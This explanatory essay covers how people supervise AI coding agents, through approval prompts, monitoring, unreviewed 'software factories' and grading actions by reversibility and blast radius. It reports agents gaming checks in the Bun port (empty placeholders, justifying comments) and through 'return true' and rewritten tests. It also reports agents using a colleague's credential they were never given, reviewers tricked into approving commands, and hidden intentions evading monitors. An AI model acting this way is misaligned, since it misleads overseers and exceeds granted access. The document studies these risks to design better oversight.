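A harness can also hide problems from the people who maintain it. Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* compares the developer to a manager who sets goals, watches summary figures and steps in when something goes wrong. The developer might receive an alert only when the success rate falls below 98%. But the figures leave out anything that nobody chose to measure. The article therefore recommends "Go See", a manufacturing practice in which managers visit the place where the work happens. For the developer, this means closely reading three complex pull requests, picked at random, each week. In the article's hypothetical example, the developer finds code that passes every test but will become too slow as the system grows, and then changes the harness to prevent the problem.

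Morris would eventually have agents help improve the harness too. They would study test results and data from the live system, recommend changes and score them for risk, cost and benefit. People would review each recommendation at first, but might later let some take effect automatically.

### Porting Bun with about 64 agents

The most detailed example of large-scale supervision comes from Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes translating more than 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage much of a program's memory themselves, and mistakes had repeatedly caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust can detect many of these mistakes before the program runs.

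The project took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at the model's public price. At its peak, around 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Sumner estimates the job would have taken three engineers about a year. He used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. This account is his own, and he has an interest in the result because Anthropic, which makes the model, employs him and owns Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Sumner tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections.

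After that, Sumner mostly monitored the agents and changed their process when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a working folder began to use commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Sumner had Claude ban those commands and resumed the run. Later, some agents made code compile (translate into a runnable program) by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. In both cases Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing each file, as Morris recommends.

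Some of Bun's tests use so much memory or disk space that they can disrupt everything else on a machine. Sumner decided that instructions alone wouldn't isolate the agents well enough, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Three kinds of automated check did most of the work:

- The compiler found about 16,000 errors after a restructuring of the new code. The agents used these as a list of repairs.
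- The reviewing agents saw only each change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They found faults that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same memory twice.
- Bun's existing tests contained more than a million individual checks. They were written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions.

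The tests were the most important check, because only they could show across the whole program that Bun still behaved as before. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner waited until every test passed on all six supported platforms, confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any, and tried some commands by hand. Sumner also read a lot of the code alongside the original, but relied on the reviewing agents for the rest. Then Sumner merged the code. The individual edits were therefore HOTL while Sumner was monitoring, and the merge was HITL.

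The merge wasn't a general release, so the team still had time to find remaining faults. By July it had fixed all 19 known faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust removed a safety check from the release build to save time, along with a necessary step inside it. The debug build kept the step and worked normally.

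Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy, which supports Sumner's account that the port was in real use. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed any other difference.

Most projects don't have such good checks. A port has an existing program to copy, and Bun already had a large set of tests covering much of the correct behaviour. A new feature has neither until somebody specifies what it should do. Even the delivery-fee fault got past the shop's tests, presumably because none of them covered pressing "pay" twice.

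### When only a model approves a step

The three actions that stopped for the user were HITL, but the 713 that Auto-review approved weren't, because only people count as humans in the loop. Critics can object that those 713 may not have been HOTL either, since that requires someone to be monitoring the agent with enough time to intervene. If the developer was asleep and nobody was due to check the work, they were HOOTL.

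A person who is only available to answer questions isn't monitoring. An automatic reviewer normally involves a person only after it has refused something, so nobody hears about a dangerous action it wrongly approves. In most of the wrong approvals Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Testers at OpenAI also misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or cause harm inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

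Supporters can answer that developers often don't review each action carefully anyway. For those who turn approval prompts off or approve them by habit, an imperfect automatic reviewer may be an improvement. Anthropic accepts that auto mode could be worse for someone who already checks every action carefully. The argument therefore depends on how people respond to approval prompts, and it defends automatic review as a safety measure, not as a form of human oversight.

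People also decide what the sandbox allows and what the reviewer should block, but that alone doesn't put them fully on the loop. OpenAI's security team also looks at some actions afterwards, mainly those that trigger an alert. Thoughtworks' weekly reading of random pull requests is better suited to finding mistakes that every automated check has missed, but it happens too late to prevent them.

The same objection applies to a harness that runs without anyone watching. Morris acknowledges that a mature harness might look much like humans out of the loop, and expects this for standard work that teams do often. The team would have to arrange for a person to stay on the loop for the refund script. The script could refund ten customers, notify the support team and pause for an hour before continuing automatically, which would give a colleague who remembered the phone calls time to stop it.

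## The case for code that no human reviews

In February 2026, three engineers at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to businesses' computer systems, announced that they were building software without reading any of the code. Justin McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, states their two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026): humans must not write code, and humans must not review it. He calls the arrangement a software factory. People describe what they want, and agents write the code, test it and revise it until it works. No person has to check a particular change, so the writing and merging of code are human-out-of-the-loop.

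The rules don't cover action approval, so a team that follows them could still require a person to approve the refund script.

The team's confidence came from a change in the models. Before late 2024, according to McCarthy, when an agent worked on a program for a long time, mistakes built up until the program collapsed. With a version of Claude 3.5 from October 2024, long runs began to improve programs instead. The team formed in July 2025 and wrote "hands off" into its charter within the first hour, as an experiment to see how far it could get without writing code by hand.

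Supporters also think that reading a diff is an indirect way to check whether software works. The reader has to predict what the program will do, while a machine can run it thousands of times and record the results. Navan Chauhan, one of the three engineers, argues in navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026) that nobody should spend half an hour working out from a diff what an agent did, and that the agent should supply proof, such as a run that shows the fault and a later run without it.

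Some code review is also cursory. In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an employee of the software company describes asking an agent to remove an abandoned experiment, glancing at the diff, clicking "approve" and letting the change merge automatically. The task took five minutes of the employee's time and cost $1.32. The approval met the company's review requirement but would have caught very little. A team that reviews like this loses little by stopping, and may benefit if stopping forces it to build better checks.

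### Why ordinary tests were not enough

The hands-off experiment made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is "return true", a line of code that makes a function return "true" whatever its input.

Suppose the online shop's agent writes a function to decide whether an order has already been charged for delivery. The only test presses "pay" twice and checks that the function returns "yes" the second time. A function that always returns "yes" passes, but it also treats every first press as a repeat, so the shop never charges for delivery.

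More tests of the same kind help only up to a point, because they are usually kept in the codebase. Even if a team stops the agent from changing them, the agent can still read them and tailor its code to pass them.

StrongDM's engineers also had difficulty testing their software because much of it used AI itself. Such a program may respond to the same request in several acceptable ways, and a test that expects one exact answer will fail most of them.

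### How the factory decides that software works

Work begins with a description, which the team calls a seed. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase may be enough. Some seeds are much more detailed. StrongDM published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, as a specification in three documents, with no code. Anyone who wants the program has their own agent build it from the documents.

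After the agents have written a program, the factory runs it through scenarios, which are stories about somebody using the product from start to finish. In the shop's case, a customer might put two items in the basket, press "pay", see the page hang, press again and check what the shop has charged. The team often stores its scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them, much as AI researchers test a model on a "holdout" set of examples kept out of its training. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the method to hiring an outside team of testers, which is effective but expensive.

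An AI model then judges whether each run would have satisfied the user. The coding agents receive the results and revise the program until the scenarios pass and stay passing. This feedback weakens the secrecy somewhat, because agents can fit the program to the same scenarios over many revisions without having read them.

StrongDM's software also has to work with other companies' services, including Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. Thousands of simulated users an hour would exceed those services' usage limits and might set off their abuse detection. The team therefore had agents build imitations, or "digital twins", of six services. As Willison understood it, the agents received a service's public documentation and wrote a small program that responded the same way. Jay Taylor, the third engineer, added that the twins had to work with the popular code libraries used to connect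 to the real services. In one demonstration, simulated new employees introduced themselves in the imitation Slack before they needed access to other systems.

The shop could use a twin of its payment provider to create situations that are hard to produce on demand, such as a lost connection after the provider charges the card but before it confirms the payment. It could also run the refund script a thousand times without moving any money.

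Several programmers were sceptical in *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of the manifesto. One pointed out that if a twin is wrong, the test results will be wrong too. A former StrongDM customer doubted that the twins could keep up with changes to the real services. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* partly addresses these concerns by saying that the team compares each twin with the live service until it finds no more differences. But the comparison can reveal differences only in behaviour the team tries out, and the team has to repeat it whenever the service changes.

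All this testing uses a lot of AI. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on its models has room for improvement. Willison estimates that this comes to about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

### What a 95% satisfaction score leaves unknown

McCarthy's team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user. Suppose the shop simulates 1,000 purchases after the delivery-fee fix, with these results:

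| Scenario | Runs | Judged satisfactory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer presses "pay" once | 700 | 700 | 100% |
| The customer presses "pay" twice while the page loads | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| The customer loses the connection and pays again on a phone | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All scenarios | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall score is 95% (950 out of 1,000), even though nearly half of the simulated customers who switched to a phone had a bad result. The score depends on how often the shop runs each scenario. If the three scenarios counted equally, the same software would score 84%. Neither figure predicts what real customers will experience unless the mix of simulated purchases resembles the real one.

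Even when 700 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be about 0.4% (a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a shop with 100,000 such orders a month could have more than 400 failures a month. The score also weights all failures equally, so a confusing message counts as much as a double charge.

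The biggest gap is anything that no scenario covers. If nobody thinks to include customers whom support staff have already refunded by phone, the refund script could score 100% and still pay forty people twice. Security faults are easy to overlook for the same reason. One Hacker News commenter argued that testers won't look for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary form, unless someone who understands the code tells them to.

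*The Principles* recommends replaying past incidents and simulating deliberate misuse, which would help with known dangers and some unknown ones. Human reviewers also miss things, but they may notice something odd that they weren't looking for, and in the factory no human reads the code.

McCarthy's manifesto gives no satisfaction scores or fault counts, so it is hard to tell from it how much this matters in practice. Another commenter complained that people building such systems keep naming their ideas without measuring them.

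### One model judging another

A score is also only as reliable as the model that awards it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the same kind of technology both writes the code and decides whether it works. A person testing a colleague's work brings different assumptions and may notice what the colleague missed, whereas two copies of a model may make the same mistake. If the coding agent and the judge both take "one delivery charge per order" to mean one charge per parcel, the agent will get the fee wrong and the judge will approve it. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent doesn't help, because the error comes from a shared misreading rather than from cheating.

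Copies of a model don't always share errors, though. Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline* describes an agent that wrote a serious security flaw into a chat program. The flaw let any user post in anyone's chat by changing an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model, working as a reviewer, found it before release, much as Claude's reviewing agents caught faults in the Bun port.

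These cases show that a fresh copy of the model with a different task can be useful. They can't show how many faults both copies missed, and the chat project still needed 32 corrections after the agent had written the code. A judge from another developer might miss fewer of the same faults, but models trained on similar material could still share some misunderstandings.

### Shapiro's five levels

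StrongDM's factory is at the top of a scale that Dan Shapiro proposed in January 2026, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The scale runs from zero to five. The table follows the summary in Willison's *The Five Levels* (2026) and adds the nearest mode of supervision for the code.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program with help from AI suggestions | HITL |
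| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over small, unimportant pieces and reviews them fully | HITL |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line | HITL |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time while AI writes most of it | HITL |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans while agents do the rest | HOTL, if someone monitors the agents |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and gets software back | HOOTL |

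The word "dark" comes from a factory run by the robot maker Fanuc, where the lights can stay off because robots don't need to see. Shapiro knew of only a handful of people working at level five, all in teams of fewer than five. Willison had already met one such team and later identified it as StrongDM's.

Phoenix argues in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* that the right level depends on the codebase, and in particular on how well its checks can show that a change works, rather than on getting better models. By that reasoning, the shop might reach level five for its delivery calculations, where the right answer is a number, and stay at level three for the design of its checkout page. A higher level isn't necessarily an achievement, because Shapiro's scale describes how little people handle the code, and a puzzle game and a hospital's login system could both be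 at level five.

### What people still do

StrongDM says the people in its factory define what the software should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter. Chauhan gives an example of a factory that fixes bugs. An agent first decides whether a report describes a real fault or requests a new feature. It then tries to reproduce the fault, and if it can't, it records what it tried and stops. Otherwise, it changes the code, repeating the test after each edit until the fault disappears, and submits the change with its evidence.

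People have to set all this up by choosing what kind of fault the factory should handle, which parts of the system are off limits and what would count as proof. They also have to allow an agent to do nothing. Chauhan warns that an agent told to fix a fault that doesn't exist may invent one and fix that. When a run goes wrong, people are supposed to repair the process that allowed it, as Morris recommends.

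People also decide what to build and whether the finished product is good. A model can check that a customer paid once for delivery, but the shop's owners must still decide whether to charge for delivery at all.

One Hacker News commenter called the claim of working without human input a sleight of hand, since people write and maintain the scenarios just as they used to write and maintain code. That is partly right, so "no human review" describes the code better than it describes the whole process. But more people can read a scenario than can read a diff. The shop's support staff could read a list of refund scenarios and point out that phone refunds are missing, even if none of them could follow the script.

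Chauhan no longer argues for leaving people out of everything, though the aim is still "to remove yourself from the loop entirely". Chauhan now prefers to let obvious work go through automatically and hold risky work at a checkpoint until a person has looked at it.

### Who is responsible for unread code

If an access-control program let a stranger into a company's systems because of a fault that nobody had seen, it might be hard to say who should pay. Stanford Law School names three candidates: the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code and the company that sold the product. Software law has relied on product liability, professional licensing and contract warranties, but Stanford Law School argues that none of these was designed for software that nobody had reviewed.

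Customers would also struggle to judge the risk beforehand, even if a seller told them truthfully that agents wrote the program, that other agents tested it against imitation services and that its satisfaction score was above the company's threshold. In February 2026 no industry standard defined a good enough score, and auditors had no method for checking one. Contracts didn't help, because sellers were using the same "as is" disclaimers they had used for software that people wrote and reviewed.

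A seller could instead offer a warranty based on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of the twins. Stanford Law School knew of no company that had done so. It explains that insurers have no category for such software and that investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

Responsibility may be easier to assign than this suggests, at least inside the company. Someone chose the scenarios and decided what score was good enough to ship, and an investigator could ask whether they had chosen carefully. But nobody can vouch for a particular change, as the Linux kernel's rule requires a contributor to do. Stanford Law School worries most that, even if unreviewed code turns out better than human code, engineers who stopped reading code years earlier may be unable to find out why it failed.

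### What happened to StrongDM's factory

StrongDM had little time to show how well its approach would work over time. Delinea (2026), another access-management company, had agreed to buy it three weeks before the manifesto appeared, and completed the purchase on 5 March. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product to prove that a verified human had authorised an agent's actions, and named software factories as one use for it.

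In May, McCarthy was still promoting digital twins at Heavybit's *Write-Only Code Summit* (2026), where another company founder gave a talk called "Code Review Has to Go". McCarthy now runs a company called Diffusion and, according to a conference profile on Sched, works on software factories for "high-consequence settings".

More companies use the term "software factory" than follow StrongDM's rules. The @IT overview *「ソフトウェアファクトリー」とは結局何か* (一色, 2026) describes projects at OpenAI, Uber and the Japanese company freee, which is aiming for a "Selective Dark Factory" in which people choose where to exercise judgement. Meta merges some changes that no person has reviewed, but other companies have a person make the final decision. The factory described in Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* has merged more than 360 pull requests since late April, and every change to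 production needs a person's approval. In one case, the agents took a customer's problem from report to tested fix, and the main human contribution was deciding whether to merge it.

Shrivu's *Designing Software for Software Factories* describes a gradual move from that arrangement towards StrongDM's. People review the agents' work at certain stages, and the team uses each correction to improve the factory, so that review should eventually become unnecessary. These reviews give the team some evidence before it stops reading the code. If reviewers have checked the last 500 changes of a certain kind carefully and found nothing wrong, the team has a better reason to stop than a rule adopted on the first day.

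### Osmani's reply

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, accepts much of the argument. Osmani, who according to 一色's overview now works on Claude Code at Anthropic, had already written in June that reading every line was over. In Osmani's view, people should instead decide at the start what the product is for, how the system should fit together and what standard it must meet, and at the end whether the evidence is good enough to ship. In between, they can redirect an agent or take over from it.

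Osmani disagrees with StrongDM about whether anyone should read the code. In Osmani's "lights-on" factory, people review it where automated checks are weak or where a choice will affect how easy the software is to maintain. Tests can pass despite a bad decision. Osmani gives the example of an agent that has to add GitHub as a login option, finds room on the screen for only three options and drops one that customers wanted. If the agent also changes the tests to match, they will all pass.

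Osmani built a small factory to try the idea on a film app. A search feature went through in seven minutes, but a feature for saving favourite films took 56 because the checks rejected it twice and a person had to make a decision partway through. Osmani credits the automated checks with catching real problems that a single attempt might have left in, which supports the emphasis both Osmani and StrongDM place on checking.

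Osmani's experience with a favourites feature also supports reading the code. Osmani merged the feature after the tests passed and it seemed to work in a browser. A couple of days later, Osmani wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon, but couldn't explain how the feature worked and had to go through it step by step.

A StrongDM engineer could reply that nobody needed to understand the feature, since an agent could have made the change and run the scenarios again. That is probably true for a small visual effect, but not understanding the code becomes a problem when the agents can't fix a fault and a person who hasn't kept up with the code has to. Osmani's alternative is to read only the code that the checks cover poorly, but a team has to know where its checks are poor to do that, and it may not find out until something breaks.

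## The case for choosing by reversibility and blast radius

Approval, supervision and full autonomy each seem to suit a different kind of work. Most people would accept a check before the refund script pays out money, but few would want to approve every edit to a scratch file. Some writers therefore think a team should choose a mode for each action, based on how easily the team could undo a mistake and how much damage the mistake could do.

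An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on ten principles for managing agents, including human oversight. Under that principle, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, because they can't approve every action in a long chain of work. Oversight can include prior approval, live monitoring and later review in batches.

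Two 2026 papers explain why an agent's ability shouldn't decide how much supervision it gets. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do. One of the company's systems can find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. It could do all of this alone, but a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. A second system only gives advice, partly because engineers can't undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment in a well.

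Safin and Balta similarly distinguish an agent's autonomy from its "agency", meaning what it can perceive and change. People have less chance to correct an agent's errors when it has more autonomy, so Safin and Balta would give a highly autonomous agent fewer powers. An agent that can only read new laws and summarise them might run all day unattended, while one that files contracts might need a person to start each step.

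### Can the team undo it, in time and at what cost?

An action with an undo command may still be irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly: a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version.

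A bad edit to a saved file on the developer's own machine normally meets all three conditions. Publishing customers' addresses fails the last one because strangers may have copied the addresses, no matter how good the backups are. Reverting a file on one computer doesn't retract a release, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises teams to judge an undo by its consequences.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The last column applies them to the online shop.

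| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Reading the checkout code |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration, under the three conditions | Act, then notify | Editing a private file that has a saved copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step that gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Renting a server that the shop can cancel for a small fee |
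| R3, hard to recover | Human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | No way to recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Sending customer data to a stranger |

The same kind of action, such as sending an email, can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. Safin and Balta describe a public office where an agent emails incoming documents to the responsible department. They count this as reversible because the recipients can correct the mistake if a document goes to the wrong place. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, deliberately emailing information to outsiders is irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message.

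Whether a change can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices the fault. Suppose the shop keeps backups for 30 days and an agent's change garbles one delivery address in 500. If staff take six weeks to notice, they will no longer have a backup from before the change. A crashed checkout page is a more serious fault at first, but customers will complain within minutes and the shop can reinstall the old version.

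Even a successful undo can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edit after the file had changed again. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's work but also erased the later edit, in all four versions of the test. A more selective method preserved the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the method left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. Similarly, the shop would lose today's orders if it restored last night's database.

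### What the agent's credentials can reach

Blast radius depends on the people, systems and data that an agent can reach with its credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The size of the task is a poor guide to it. The delivery-fee fix changes only four lines, but an agent with full access to the production database could erase every order while working on it. If the agent could reach only a test database, the same mistaken command would erase only invented data.

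A task's effects on people, systems and data need to be assessed separately. A faulty line of code on the checkout page could affect every customer without damaging any stored records. Copying one table to a public folder involves a single system but could expose everyone listed in it.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces how blast radius grows over six levels of autonomy. A simple autocomplete tool affects the line the developer is writing. An agent that runs commands can affect the developer's machine and any connected services. An agent that works without step-by-step approval can affect shared infrastructure and production before a person checks the result.

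Agents may also use credentials that nobody gave them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took real coding sessions and had an AI model continue them by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the system rejected the agent's credential, and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Agents misused the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model. A team that counts only the permissions it granted can therefore underestimate the blast radius.

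### Four combinations

Putting the two dimensions together gives a simple grid:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small blast radius | Out of the loop: the agent proceeds and nobody has to check | Ask for confirmation, or replace the action with a recoverable delete |
| Large blast radius | On the loop: release in stages while a person watches the measurements | Require careful prior approval, or ban the action |

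A new checkout page belongs at the bottom left if the shop can restore the old page quickly. Showing the new page to 1% of customers first limits the harm, and the person watching can notice problems early enough for the undo to be useful. Erasing the order database belongs at the bottom right. If the agent never has a good reason to do that, a ban is better than an approval prompt, which a tired developer could approve by mistake.

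*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how to turn such a grid into software. The system first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody has classified therefore waits for approval. Broad categories will stop many harmless actions, but very detailed ones take a lot of work to maintain.

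The grid also leaves out some relevant considerations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Besides the severity of the harm, its other criteria include whether an independent check can show that the action was right, and whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads, as a stranger could by writing a false bug report. Waiting for a developer to wake up can also do harm, for example if the shop is overcharging a customer every minute.

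### Scores that combine the two dimensions

Anthropic has published a severity scale that combines reversibility and blast radius in one number. It used the scale to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged:

- 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is harm to production, such as deleting rows from a live database.
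- 10 is irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code.

A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Rating this separately is useful because deleting a customer's record does the same damage whether or not the user wanted it, but it is the agent's mistake only if the user didn't.

Anthropic had a model assign these scores after the sessions to measure harm, so the scale wasn't designed for choosing a mode. The same score can also cover both a brief fault that affects every customer and the permanent loss of one developer's notes. The shop would want a staged rollout for the first and a recoverable delete for the second. At the upper end, though, the grid matches Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

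GuardedAct, a system for repairing server failures, does use a score to decide whether to ask a person. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) gives the formula:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Here B is the action's estimated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the options being considered, and r is how easily someone can reverse that type of action, from 0 to 1. Undoing a settings change has an r of 0.9, and a restart has 0.1. GuardedAct proceeds automatically if the result is at least 0.6.

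A restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.1, so it goes to a person. A restart with 40% of that blast radius scores 0.64 and runs automatically. But the formula compares each action only with its alternatives, so a restart that interrupts 4,000 customers would run automatically if another option would interrupt 10,000. A team using such a score would also need a fixed limit on the number of people affected.

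### When approval is worth the cost

The same reasoning can be expressed in money. As an illustration, let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and L the loss if nobody does. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. Review prevents a share c of that loss, so approval pays when:

p × c × L > the cost of review

Suppose an AI coding agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake and a reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it. If a mistake in renaming a variable would cost $20 to repair, review is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $20, or $0.20, which pays for eight seconds of a developer's time at $90 an hour. If the mistake would destroy data worth $200,000, review is worth $2,000, or about 22 hours of the developer's time.

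*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for deciding when a person should check data that software has read from a document. It concludes that one confidence threshold won't suit every field, because errors are more harmful in some fields than in others. For the same reason, 99% confidence may be enough for an agent to rename a variable without review, but not to delete a database.

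Asking for approval of every rename can make the important approvals less useful. If constant prompts make the developer careless and c falls from 50% to 5%, reviewing the $200,000 action is worth $200 instead of $2,000.

Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the business. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the shop, which is worth $1 million. With c at 50%, each review is worth only $50 under the rule, so a $60 review would not be worthwhile. But if the agent takes that action ten times a day without review, the shop has about a 31% chance of failing within a year, and a failed shop can't make up the loss with savings from later years.

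The estimates are also least reliable for rare disasters, since a team may never have seen one. L may leave out losses that fall on other people. Customers whose addresses leak haven't agreed to accept that risk in exchange for cheaper software development. For actions with these risks, a team has more reason to remove the agent's ability to take them than to calculate the value of a review.

### Engineering can change the grade

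Redesigning an action can change its place in the grid. A team may do better to try that first, because approval doesn't make a mistake smaller or easier to reverse.

The refund script starts with access to the whole production database. The shop could give it a narrower credential that can refund up to $500 in delivery fees a day but can't read addresses or delete orders. If the script could previously lose up to $200,000, the limit reduces L to $500. With the same p and c, the value of reviewing a day's refunds falls from $2,000 to $5. The limit also applies at night, when no reviewer is available.

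Safin and Balta call this kind of restriction "tool fencing". The tool rejects a forbidden request, so the limit doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. They also recommend "write staging", in which the agent creates a draft that has no effect until a person or a later step finalizes it. For example, the agent could prepare a list of refunds, and the shop could discard the list if it included the forty customers whom support staff had already repaid.

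Delayed deletion works similarly. The system hides an old customer account for 30 days before erasing it. The agent shouldn't have permission to shorten the delay, or a mistaken command could still delete the account immediately.

Backups make more actions reversible if the agent can't erase them and the team has practised restoring them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the system automatically save the current state before any destructive action. It acknowledges that this can't undo a sent email or a published message, and would require human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

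*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command in a copy of the agent's environment. An approver then judges what the command did instead of guessing from its text. If the result is harmful, Caper rolls it back and gives the agent the reason. In tests on two benchmarks, Caper had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than all six systems it was compared with on each. A trial run is especially useful for a command such as "run cleanup", whose name doesn't reveal which files it will delete. But it is safe only if the command's effects stay inside the copy, so it wouldn't work for a command that sends real money.

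These measures take time to build, and some actions remain dangerous. The shop can limit how many customer records an agent can read, but if the agent publishes those records, restoring a backup won't make them private again.

### Earning autonomy through a track record

Redesigning an action reduces the loss an error could cause, whereas a good track record is evidence that an error is unlikely. Under the Singapore principle, when an agent proves reliable, teams can give it more autonomy by relaxing its approval requirements.

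In Safin and Balta's public office, for example, the designers considered having an expert approve every classification before the agent sent a document on. They left this checkpoint out of the live system as the classifications became more accurate. The agent now asks an expert only when its confidence falls below a set level.

Zheng and colleagues would let an organisation loosen or tighten its supervision of an agent. It might start with an agent that only recommends repairs, let the agent carry them out once the team has better ways to reverse them, and return to recommendations if conditions change. The organisation could make these changes without reassessing what the agent can do.

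The larger the possible loss, the longer the record needs to be. After 300 correct refunds in a row, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. If each error costs $10, the expected loss is at most ten cents per refund, and the shop might reasonably stop checking. For an action that could lose $200,000, the same record leaves an expected loss of up to $2,000 each time.

An agent's track record is also evidence only about similar work under similar conditions. Three hundred correct refunds are little evidence that the agent can safely reorganise the database. Replacing the model may also make the old evidence unreliable. When Lim and Neo compared three recent models in three scenarios, a different model overstepped most often in each.

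### Safe steps can add up to an unsafe sequence

One objection to grading actions individually is that harmless actions can be harmful in combination. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Both actions may be routine, but together they can leak the credentials.

*SABER* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents' safety, found that sequences of individually plausible actions caused harm in 21% of runs on average, with a range of 5.7% to 37.6% depending on the model. The runs were designed to test safety, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but they show that a team can't rely on judging each command separately.

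Supporters can answer that earlier actions should affect the grade of later ones. Once a session has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send data elsewhere as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In tests on recorded agent runs, they could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The software would have required approval in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required it in 18.

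Over 1,209 harmless runs, the extra protection would have raised the number of prompts only slightly, from 1,895 under the simpler rule to 1,904. All 11 additional catches came from treating web page visits as actions that can also send information out. The test couldn't show whether a person would have refused the dangerous requests.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action receives a score from 0 to 1, and the agent must stop for new authorisation when the total reaches a limit. At the shop, this could stop a thousand small refunds that nobody would question individually. But it might miss the leaked credentials, because reading the document would score zero and the email would score the same as any other email.

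Errors can also spread when an agent builds on work that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a calculation of review costs. If the average harm from an unreviewed action were a third of the cost of review and errors didn't spread, the cheapest policy would be to review nothing. With the spread the paper assumes, it is to review about a fifth of actions, and about 92% when the harm rises to 80% of the review cost. A team could therefore review a sample of low-risk actions even when, under the simple rule, no single one is worth checking.

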